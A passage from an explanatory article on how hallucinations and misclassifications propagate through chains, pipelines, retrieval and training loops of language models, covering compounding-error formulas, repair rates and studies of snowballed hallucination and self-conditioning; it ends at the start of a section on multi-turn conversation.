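# How errors spread when language models feed other language models

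## What chains and loops of language models are

In a chain of language models, text from one model becomes input to another. The chain becomes a loop when that text later returns to the same model or is used to train a newer one. A company might use one model to pull figures out of financial filings and another to write them up. A chatbot might answer a question from web pages that a different chatbot wrote. Developers train new models on copies of the web, which now contain text by older models. In each case, a mistake in one output can reach the next, where it may survive, change or disappear. *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls such compounding effects a cascade and criticises many safety evaluations for testing foundation models (the large general-purpose models inside other products) without the components around them.

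### How a model produces text, and how it goes wrong

A language model, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it, is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to other words. To generate text, a program picks one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer string. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

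The string so far is the context. It holds the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, any documents that a program has pasted in, and whatever the model has already produced. The model processes this text the same way whoever wrote it, so one model's output can serve as another's input without adaptation. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, which stay fixed while the model answers questions. An error can therefore enter the context, which lasts only until the session ends, or the weights, which persist across sessions.

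A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts from a sorting task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and label each one. Any language model can do this job, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

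$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is its error rate on the sorting task ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so the model can sort right dates from wrong ones little better than chance for people whose birthdays do not appear in the training text. That puts err<sub>iiv</sub> near one half and pushes err towards one. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but then its output would not match the distribution of real text, which is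 what pretraining optimises for.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so errors can start in a chain even without a bad source. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates from the flawed text that developers actually train on.

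Later phases of training reduce hallucinations but don't remove them. One proposed explanation is that benchmarks reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining scores zero, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks get models that guess. The claim that this incentive accounts for the hallucinations of current systems is more speculative than the arithmetic.

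A model can also make mistakes when the right document is in its context. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews earlier work on models that had to judge whether a conclusion follows from a given premise. Their answers sometimes depended on whether the conclusion occurred in the training data, regardless of the premise.

The other basic error is misclassification, in which the model assigns the wrong label. Jurafsky and Martin describe how a language model can classify sentiment. A program gives the model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The more probable word becomes the label. A wrong label is hard to notice because it is a single word with no surrounding text that might reveal the mistake, and a program often acts on it before a person sees it. Anthropic's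 *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes a common design called routing, in which a classifier sends refund requests to one prompt and technical questions to another. If the label is wrong, the later steps may produce text that is well written but addresses the wrong problem.

### Three routes from output to input

In an invented example, Tarn Ferries carried 4.0 million passengers in 2024 and 4.1 million in 2025, and its annual report gives both numbers correctly. A bank uses a model to extract them, and the model returns 4.7 million for 2025.

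The most direct way for one model's output to reach another is a pipeline, a fixed sequence of model calls in which each output is an input to the next. Each call is a stage, and the point where text passes between two stages is a handoff. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline for financial questions to see how far planted false figures would spread. Its Researcher stage extracts figures from company filings, its Analyst computes changes and ratios, its Writer turns these into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and its Reviewer checks that the narrative doesn't contradict itself. The stages after the Researcher don't have the filings and work only from the previous stage's text, with no record of where a number came from or how certain it was.

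The ferry figure goes through the same four stages. The analysis stage divides 4.7 by 4.0 and reports growth of 17.5%, when the true growth is 2.5%. The writing stage describes a strong year driven by returning tourists, a new hallucination that explains the earlier one. The reviewing stage has only 4.0, 4.7 and 17.5% to compare, and these are consistent with each other, so it passes the report. Singh and Pawar put the delay at three to five seconds per stage, so the whole process takes perhaps 12 to 20 seconds.

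Suppose the bank then posts the report on its website, where it can reach other models through retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches for documents relevant to a question and places them in the model's context, and the model answers from them. The answer takes seconds, but the search can find a page only after the search engine has indexed it. A crawler may pick up a page on a busy news site within minutes and take weeks to reach one on a small site. Meanwhile, a trade newsletter runs the bank's report through a summarising model, and a travel site has another model rewrite the newsletter. When somebody asks an assistant how fast Tarn Ferries is growing, the search returns all three pages, and each gives 17.5%.

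The text of those pages doesn't show that they come from the same source. Kumari describes a similar case in *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?*, where a gadget review is turned into a summary, then a buying guide, then a rewrite, and an assistant retrieves them all. Several sites seem to agree, though only one person ever tested the gadget. If the user then publishes the assistant's answer, a later search can find that too, which turns the chain into a loop.

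Training is the slowest route, because it usually takes months to get from a web crawl to a released model. Developers of closed models do not publish the details of their training data, but according to Jurafsky and Martin, open models are trained mainly on Common Crawl, a series of web snapshots made by a nonprofit of the same name, each with billions of pages. Developers remove duplicates and filter the pages for quality and safety before training. If the 17.5% figure survives this process, it is stored in the model's weights, and the model may give it with no document in its context and no link for the user to check.

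It may well not have survived, because three pages are very few among billions and removing duplicates eliminates some copies, though it is less effective against rewritten ones. The bound on hallucination implies that a model tends to get facts wrong when they appear only once in the training data, and this should hold for false "facts" as well. A model may therefore turn a false figure that appeared once into a different false figure, but it is more likely to reproduce a widely repeated one intact. Since copies multiply on the retrieval route, that route affects what training picks up.

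The difference in speed also affects correction. The bank can quickly fix its extraction prompt and rerun the pipeline. The newsletter and the travel site will keep the old number until someone reports the error, the search index will lag behind any change they make, and a model trained on the earlier crawl will not change until its developer retrains it or supplies it with a corrected page. A pipeline that writes a thousand reports in a morning can therefore spread errors much faster than people can correct them along the slower routes.

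### What "without an agent" means

Nobody in the ferry story wanted to inflate the passenger numbers, and none of the models chose what to do next. "Without an agent" here means fixed orchestration, in which no component pursues goals or selects its own steps. A program written in advance runs extraction, then analysis, then writing. On the web, no single program sets the order. Publishers and users have their own aims, but the models still only respond to the prompts they get.

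This matches Anthropic's distinction between workflows, where models and tools run through "predefined code paths", and agents, where models direct their own process and use of tools. Anthropic calls the simplest workflow prompt chaining. Jurafsky and Martin define an agent as a language model that can act autonomously in the world by calling other programs, such as a search engine or a calendar. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes an agent as a model plus the software that lets it interact with an environment, and treats autonomy as a matter of degree. On any of these definitions, an assistant that reads its first search results, decides they are inadequate and writes a new query is some way towards being an agent, unlike a program that always runs one search and pastes in the top three pages.

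The definition depends on who picks the next step, which we can tell from the code without settling what goes on inside the model. A model trained by reinforcement may already have a goal of a kind, since its training rewarded some outputs over others, but the definition doesn't depend on whether it does.

The field's vocabulary is confusing, however. Singh and Pawar call their fixed sequence of four prompts a "multi-agent" pipeline, a common usage that La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) object to in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*. In multi-agent research, which goes back to the 1980s, an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes initiative, and interacts socially with other agents by competing, negotiating or enlisting their help. They argue that in most of the new systems an orchestrating program or a prompt scripts the cooperation, and that the "agents"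 often run in strict sequence or in parallel, whereas the older research dealt with agents operating concurrently and independently. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) relays the same criticism and suggests that many such systems are really distributed applications of language models.

La Malfa and colleagues grant that language models can react and take initiative, but find them lacking mainly in social abilities, so their criticism only partly overlaps with the definition above. Readers can tell whether a system has agents from how its calls are orchestrated, not from its label. If the order of calls is fixed, then "Researcher" and "Reviewer" are names for prompts, and an experiment on a "multi-agent system" is evidence about chains without agents. Anthropic warns that agents can compound errors too, but an agent can go back to the source when something looks wrong, whereas a fixed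 chain can do so only if its designer provided for it.

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, describes two properties that make accidents likely. Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly and in a set order, leaving little time to notice a fault and stop. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, however carefully people run it. The bank's pipeline is tightly coupled, but its steps follow a single path that is easy to trace. The web is closer to the reverse, because weeks may pass between one copy and the next, but no one can say which pages were derived from which.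 It is harder to say whether the two together could produce a systemic failure, one that spreads across many institutions and disables their usual means of correction.

### Three outcomes to keep apart

"Errors spread" can mean that a false claim survives, that detail is lost, or that variety is lost. Studies of chains and loops measure all three, sometimes under the same name.

A false claim survives when the report still gives 17.5%, and one can detect it by comparing the claim with the truth. Detail is lost when the report says only that passenger numbers rose, or drops a footnote about how the company counts season tickets. The report may then contain nothing false, but a reader who wanted the number can no longer get it, and one has to compare the text with its source to detect the loss. Variety is lost when a hundred models write about Tarn Ferries and all hundred pieces dwell on the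 same two facts in much the same words. Each piece may be accurate and detailed, so one can detect this loss only by looking at the pieces together. The term "model collapse" properly belongs to the training route, and covers a loss of quality or variety in models trained over successive generations on model output.

Improving one outcome can also worsen another. Losing detail removed a false claim and left "Passenger numbers rose", which is true, so a test that checked only for falsehoods would record an improvement. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2024 and 2025 showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Filters on training data face a similar problem in practice. Jurafsky and Martin note that classifiers meant to remove toxic text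 often flag harmless writing in African American English. When a filter removes these mislabelled documents, the next model loses variety.

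## How error rates combine along a chain

How often a chain of model calls ends in a correct answer depends on how often its steps go wrong and how often later steps put mistakes right. The simplest calculation leaves out the repairs. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others, and a single failure ruins the result, the chain succeeds with probability

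$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Multiplying the success rates of ten steps that are each 95% reliable gives 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60. The pipeline would get about two runs in five wrong, even though each stage looks reliable.

One can also fix the success rate s that the chain must reach and solve for its length:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length. For a success rate s of 50%, it is 69 steps when step accuracy p is 0.99 and 693 steps when p is 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the chain ten times longer, so they argue that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. But a bank has little use for a chain that works half the time. If it wants 99% of its reports to be right, a step accuracy of 0.999 allows only ten steps.

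Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration. It assumes that every step is equally accurate and that the model never corrects itself. But in their experiments, accuracy fell as a task went on, partly because models make more mistakes when their context already contains some.

The formula p<sup>n</sup> doesn't require steps to fail independently. The probability that every step succeeds is the product of each step's chance of succeeding given that all earlier steps did, so what happens after the first error doesn't affect it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) separates a step's failure rate after an error-free history from its rate after the history the model actually produced, and only the error-free rate matters for p<sup>n</sup>. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if each step's failure rate never exceeds ε, whatever came before,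 the chain fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

The formula misleads when p is an average over all outputs and errors come in clumps. Suppose a model lists ten items and gets all ten right in 95% of runs and all ten wrong in the rest. Its average accuracy per item is 95%, so the formula predicts that 60% of its lists will be flawless, but 95% are. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) treats the formula as an "intuition pump" because errors can clump this way, as when a model misreads a constraint early on and everything that depends on it fails.

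### When later stages repair errors

A figure that is wrong at one stage may be right again at the next. Let e(k) be the probability that it is wrong after stage k, ε the chance that a stage spoils a correct figure, and r the repair probability. Then

$$e(k+1) = e(k)(1-r) + (1-e(k))\,\varepsilon$$

The first term covers wrong figures that the stage leaves wrong, and the second covers correct ones that it spoils. The error rate stops changing when the stage repairs as many figures as it spoils, so that e·r = (1 − e)·ε, which gives

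$$e^* = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + r}$$

The table assumes ε = 0.05 and shows what happens to a figure that starts out correct. These rates are illustrative and don't describe any particular system.

| Stages | Wrong if r = 0 | Wrong if r = 0.1 | Wrong if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% | 15% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 32% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 33% | 20% |

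Without repair, the chain follows the p<sup>n</sup> law and the error rate climbs towards 100%. With any constant r above zero, the error rate levels off at a value that depends only on the ratio of r to ε, but that value can still be high. To keep it below 10%, each stage has to be at least nine times as likely to repair a wrong figure as to spoil a correct one.

Repair also makes the final output depend less on whether the starting figure was correct. When r = 0.2, a figure that enters the chain wrong is wrong after ten stages about 24% of the time, compared with 19% for one that enters correct. When r = 0, a figure that enters wrong always stays wrong.

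The recursion is a two-state Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates to study what happens when a model revises an answer. It cites work by Liu and Meng that uses these rates in a Markov model of repeated self-revision.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) splits r into two parts: how often a later stage detects a problem, and how often its revision is right. Across the pipelines it compared, detection rates ranged from 1.3% to 21%, and between 53% and 94% of revisions replaced the answer with another wrong one. Even the best ends of both ranges, which may not come from the same system, give an r of only 0.21 × 0.47, or about 0.1. With ε = 0.05, the error rate would then settle at about 33%. The worst ends give an r below 0.001, and nearly everything would eventually be wrong. The error rate may therefore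 level off too high to help pipelines that rely on later stages to spot mistakes unprompted.

Assuming a constant r is also optimistic. In the financial pipeline that Singh and Pawar built, 24.6% of hallucinations escaped a check at the first handoff and 89.3% escaped one at the third, because by then the text no longer held the information needed to verify the original claim. The value of r will also be low wherever two stages tend to make the same mistakes. The recursion also counts an error as repaired if a stage drops the figure, which removes the false claim but loses detail.

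Designers can add repair on purpose. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) proposes inserting a restoring stage every few steps, in which several models check the partial result and a majority vote corrects it. The error rate should stay bounded for a chain of any length if the restoring stage makes fewer errors than have built up since the last one, but the proposal reports no test of this prediction. *Cognitive Cells* also recommends putting more of the checking into early stages. This makes sense if the probability of repair falls along the chain, as in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, though the product formula alone doesn't justify it because its factors can come in any order.

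Very long chains can hardly do without error correction. Without it, a chain of a million steps has at least an even chance of success only if each step fails less than about seven times in ten million. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) treats error correction as critical, as it is in communication and computer memory, where engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts.

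### Do errors doom long outputs?

Yann LeCun applied the p<sup>n</sup> law to single tokens in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). He let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. He concluded that autoregressive models, which produce one token after another, are "doomed" without a major redesign.

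Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at e = 1%, and about every 700 tokens, perhaps a page of text, at 0.1%. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that e is constant, that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* before concluding that errors accumulate exponentially. By September 2025, his slides stated the assumption next to the formula, according to the trade site PPC Land.

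*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a commenter who offers a reason why a model would fail to recover from an error, which the formula doesn't explain. A model learns from human text, and each token it produces takes it slightly further from that text. Asked to analyse a chess game, it may write that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't contain this mistake, so the model has never learned how to continue from it, and it carries on as if the queen were gone. The commenter argued that fixing this would require an enormous collection of model mistakes followed by corrections, and that such a collection is unlikely ever to exist.

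Another commenter replied that models that write out their reasoning sometimes reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. The probability of error therefore rises and then falls, rather than growing steadily with length.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. As a text gets longer, the chance that it contains no wrong token can only fall, but the chance that its final answer is right can rise. Read strictly, LeCun's e covers only tokens after which no correct answer is possible, so it excludes slips that the model later corrects. The disagreement therefore depends on how often models make errors they can't recover from, and whether that rate stays constant. The lack of collected mistakes to train on also matters less than it did when developers trained models mainly by imitation. Where a program can check the result, as with code and mathematical proofs, developers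 can train a model on scores for its own outputs, including the wrong ones.

LeCun has since clarified the scope of his argument. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that systems which generate many candidates and have a separate network pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". In terms of the recursion, such systems have a repair mechanism. His argument applies more directly to chains that pass on a single output from each model, because they have no such mechanism.

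### The two-rate reply

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption that every token carries the same risk. They argue that a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, decide whether an output is right, while grammar and the surrounding text more or less dictate the rest. This gives a formula with two error rates:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

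Here k is the number of key tokens among n. Fang and colleagues measured that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If every token in a 1,000-token output has a 1% chance of making the output wrong, the output is correct 0.004% of the time. If only 90 tokens (9%) carry that risk, it is correct 40% of the time.

That is a large improvement, but at greater lengths the result depends on how k grows. The next table continues the example to 10,000 tokens, still with e<sub>key</sub> at 1% and e<sub>non</sub> at zero.

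| How key tokens increase with length | Key tokens in 10,000 | Chance that the output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 900 | 0.01% |
| With the square root | 285 | 6% |
| With the logarithm | 120 | 30% |
| Not at all beyond 90 | 90 | 40% |

If the share of key tokens stays at 9%, the decay is still exponential but takes about eleven times as long. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this only by assuming that the number of key tokens (k) grows more slowly than the total number of tokens (n), which they call a hypothesis. Their paper also describes the ratio of k to n as "small and stable", but under that assumption the ratio would fall as the text grows. The error rate on ordinary tokens (e<sub>non</sub>) also has to keep shrinking as the text grows, because even a rate of one in ten thousand would by itself cut the chance of a correct 10,000-token output to 37%.

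The reply assembles other people's results and contains no new experiments. Its limitations section calls it "a synthesis, not a derivation" and notes that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Some of the results also measure something different from what the reply uses them to show. Fang and colleagues' 9% is the share of tokens that are hard to predict without distant context, not the share whose errors ruin an answer. Another result, that a model can compress its context by 99% with little loss of accuracy, shows that a model needs to keep little of what it has read, but doesn't show that long outputs contain a fixed number of risky decisions.

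Arbuzov and colleagues also point to self-consistency, a method that samples many answers to the same question and takes the most common one. It raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 17.9 percentage points. They say a model of uniform errors can't explain this gain, but it can if the wrong answers vary enough. Even if errors compound until only 40% of the samples are right, the right answer is still the most common when the other 60% are scattered over dozens of different answers.

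More recent measurements partly support the reply. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected computing faults into a Phi model at individual steps of generation. Faults at most steps left accuracy roughly unchanged, but faults at two particular steps cut it by up to 10%. The paper suggests but does not establish that these steps produced tokens such as the numbers in a calculation. The result fits the idea that few tokens are decisive, but hardware-style faults in one model are a poor substitute for a model's own mistakes, and the experiment doesn't show how k changes with length.

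Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the exponential law directly in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They gave five models of that year, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repetitive tasks with one correct answer and no access to tools. One task was to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, and another was to add long numbers. The researchers usually posed 100 problems at each length and counted an answer as correct only if every character was. The exponential law failed on all 19 curves they fitted, but in the opposite direction to the one the two-rate reply predicts. Accuracy stayed close to perfect for short strings and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 steps depending on the model and the task.

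In these tasks every character is a key token, so the two-rate formula reduces to LeCun's, and both overestimate accuracy on long strings. Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. That may be so, but visible errors alone can't explain the collapse in accuracy, because the chance of a flawless answer depends only on steps with no errors before them. The error rate on those steps must rise with position or with the length of the task, though Hou and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

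So LeCun's curve has the wrong shape for the tasks where researchers have tested it most directly, and the reply's gentler curves are still conjecture for ordinary prose. To settle part of the question, Miranda proposes fitting one model with recovery and one without to the same data, but reports no results yet. In a four-stage pipeline, the curve's shape at great lengths matters much less than how often each stage adds errors or corrects earlier ones. How often it does either depends partly on how much information the previous stage passes on.

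### Passing on several hypotheses

The problem is older than language models. Researchers used to analyse text with pipelines of specialised programs, in which one program might parse a sentence and the next use the parse to work out who did what to whom. If the parser passed on only its best guess, the next program had to build on it even when the parser had been close to choosing another. Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, instead treated the whole pipeline as a Bayesian network, a model of which quantities depend on which, with each stage's output as an uncertain quantity. For a source x, an intermediate result h and a final answer y, the calculation they approximate is

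$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,P(y \mid h, x)$$

The sum runs over every possible intermediate result, and there are usually too many to list, so the program samples them instead. It draws an intermediate result at random according to its probability, runs the next stage on it, repeats this many times and counts how often each final answer appears.

Suppose the Tarn Ferries annual report is a poor scan, and the extraction stage gives the 2025 passenger figure as 4.7 million with probability 0.40, 4.1 million with probability 0.35 and 4.2 million with probability 0.25. The next stage must determine whether passenger numbers grew by more than 10% from 4.0 million. It answers yes if it receives only the most likely figure, but no if it receives all three, because the two lower figures both imply slower growth and have a combined probability of 0.60.

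The later stage may also have its own evidence. Suppose the chairman's letter contains the phrase "a modest rise", which is five times as likely to appear if the true figure is 4.1 or 4.2 million as it is if the figure is 4.7 million. The probability of 4.7 million then drops from 40% to about 12%. Keeping the alternatives raises the repair probability because the later stage can return to a reading that the earlier one ranked second.

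When a stage passes on only the text "4.7 million", the next stage gets no information about whether the figure was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than the alternatives, or about what those alternatives were. Including the model's token probabilities would help only to a limited extent, because they apply to strings rather than claims. "4.1 million" and "4,100,000" state the same figure, but as different strings they have separate probabilities.

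A designer can get some of the benefit by running the whole pipeline several times with random sampling and comparing the final answers. This multiplies the computation, and it works best for short answers such as a number or a label, since no two 400-word reports will be identical. It also works only if the correct reading turns up often enough to affect the comparison. If the extraction stage wrongly returns 4.7 million in 99 runs out of 100, the repeated runs will agree on that figure.

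## How a model builds on its own earlier mistakes

In the ferry example, the writing stage invented returning tourists to explain growth that hadn't happened. A single model can similarly justify its own mistakes within one answer. Its words become part of its context, so after a mistake, the most likely continuation is often a justification of it. For example, when people write that a number isn't prime, they often give its factors next. A model that has wrongly written that a prime number isn't prime will therefore tend to give false factors.

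*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes this as association. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the context makes related falsehoods more likely, just as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely to follow. As in the chess example, the model has learned from human text but has to continue its own, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias.

### Snowballed hallucinations

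In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) looked for false statements that a model makes only because it has already made another. They expected these errors when the model answers before it explains and the question takes more steps of computation than the model can perform while producing one word. The first word is then partly a guess, and the model bases its explanation on it.

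"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the answer was always yes. The second asked whether a given US state had ever had a senator who attended a given university, and the answer was always no. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, and the answer was again always no. Both models began their responses with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong, and both gave a justification with every wrong answer.

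GPT-4 answered, for instance, that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. Averaged over the three sets of questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues call only these rejected claims snowballed hallucinations, because the models may not have known that the others were false. ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors, so it may often not have known that the factors were wrong.

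The correct answer to the decisive question in each check was "no", so a model that generally tends to say no would do well. Such a tendency can't fully explain GPT-4's performance, because GPT-4 had wrongly answered yes to 88% of the flight questions.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which put the reasoning before the answer, reduced the error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Most of the remaining mistakes on the flight questions were still snowballed errors. In one case, ChatGPT claimed that three flights left a city that had only two, and then named a third that didn't exist.

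These models date from 2023, but later models still recognise errors that they fail to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models corrected errors in outside text and in their own output, and found a shortfall of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 on its own output. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error led models to make some of the corrections they had missed, so they were able to make them. The paper attributes the problem to training data that contains few examples of writers noticing and fixing their mistakes.

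### Self-conditioning

A snowballed hallucination supports one particular earlier mistake. Errors in the context can also make a model less accurate on later steps that don't depend on them, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To measure it, they designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of common five-letter words. At every turn it receives a word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −40, the model should reply 12 to "apple" and then −28 to "chair".

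All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they had to reply without reasoning first, even the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which put its task accuracy below 50%.

A constant error rate would also make long runs fail, so Sinha and colleagues measured turn accuracy, which counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Turn accuracy also declined as the runs went on. Either the length of the context or the mistakes in it could have caused this, so the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. A drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 100 after an error-free history shows the effect of length, and any further drop as the researchers add errors shows the effect of the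 errors.

Both length and earlier errors reduced accuracy. Larger models handled length better, and the largest, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy still fell as the share of injected errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its context. A history of wrong totals contains examples of doing the task badly, and larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern they are given.

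The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. They were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the earlier replies was wrong, even when all of them were. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its steps wasn't enough. Telling a model to check its previous total wasn't enough either, because the checks used up context and sometimes contained arithmetic mistakes. Deleting older turns helped, but a designer can do that only when the task doesn't need them.

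Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for why these models don't build on their earlier mistakes, but don't separate their effects. Reinforcement learning may train a model to get the task right rather than to produce the likeliest continuation. The models may also be less influenced by their earlier turns, because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. The dictionary and all the earlier words were still in the context, so a model could recalculate the total from the start.

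Reasoning also lets a model do far more in a single turn. When the researchers supplied many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get beyond six. This test involved no earlier replies, so it measures how much a model can do before it goes wrong but provides little evidence about how it responds to errors in its history.

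It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters outside such a simple task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents on three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected over 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 variants and Claude models. They listed accumulated errors as one of seven types of failure, but found that planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer.

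### Longer answers and distracting text

Errors can also become more frequent when there is no earlier error to cause them. The sudden collapse in accuracy that Hou and colleagues found on repetitive tasks, which they call the accuracy cliff, fits the formula

$$P(\text{all correct}) = \exp\!\left(-\beta_0\, N\, \alpha^{N-1}\right)$$

Here N is the number of steps, β<sub>0</sub> is the basic error rate per step, and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each step added to the task. If α is 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary exponential law. The fitted values ranged from 1.003 to 1.10, and even a factor slightly above 1 has a large effect. With β<sub>0</sub> at 0.001 and α at 1.03, a 25-step answer is flawless about 95% of the time, a 50-step answer 81%, and a 100-step answer 15%. If the error rate stayed at 0.001, the 100-step answer would be flawless 90% of the time.

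The stretched exponential, rather than this formula, fitted the data best in 14 of the 19 cases, but the cliff falls at nearly the same length whichever curve is used.

Errors in earlier answers might contribute to the cliff, although errors within an answer can't explain it. Hou and colleagues put ten problems in each prompt, so mistakes in the first few answers could have affected the rest. Answers in the same reply did tend to be right or wrong together. Self-conditioning would produce that pattern, but so would anything else that made a whole reply poor.

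Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts of a task separately to see which fail. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, kept a ledger in runs of 400 steps. For each record, it wrote a running count, copied a code and added two numbers, and its own replies stayed in the context. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but there was no clear effect on the copying and adding.

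Serval also planted a mistake by changing one of the model's own counts to the true value plus ten. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number without correcting it. The later steps would count as correct under Sinha and colleagues' measure of turn accuracy, because the model kept adding one. This differs from self-conditioning because the old error persisted without causing new ones, so a test for one effect can miss the other.

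Reminding the model of the true count before every message corrected all 20 runs within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. Serval tested one in 15 runs where irrelevant text had broken the count. Four runs recovered and stayed correct to the end, four recovered but later relapsed, and five never recovered. The experiments covered one small model and one kind of task, whose instructions told the model to carry the count forward. The reminders also came from a program that always had the right answer, which few real systems have.

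### Wrong turns in conversation

When a model handles an ordinary request, its first mistake is often an assumption. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as coding, math and summarising into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several turns. In one math problem, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds how many snowballs Jay makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

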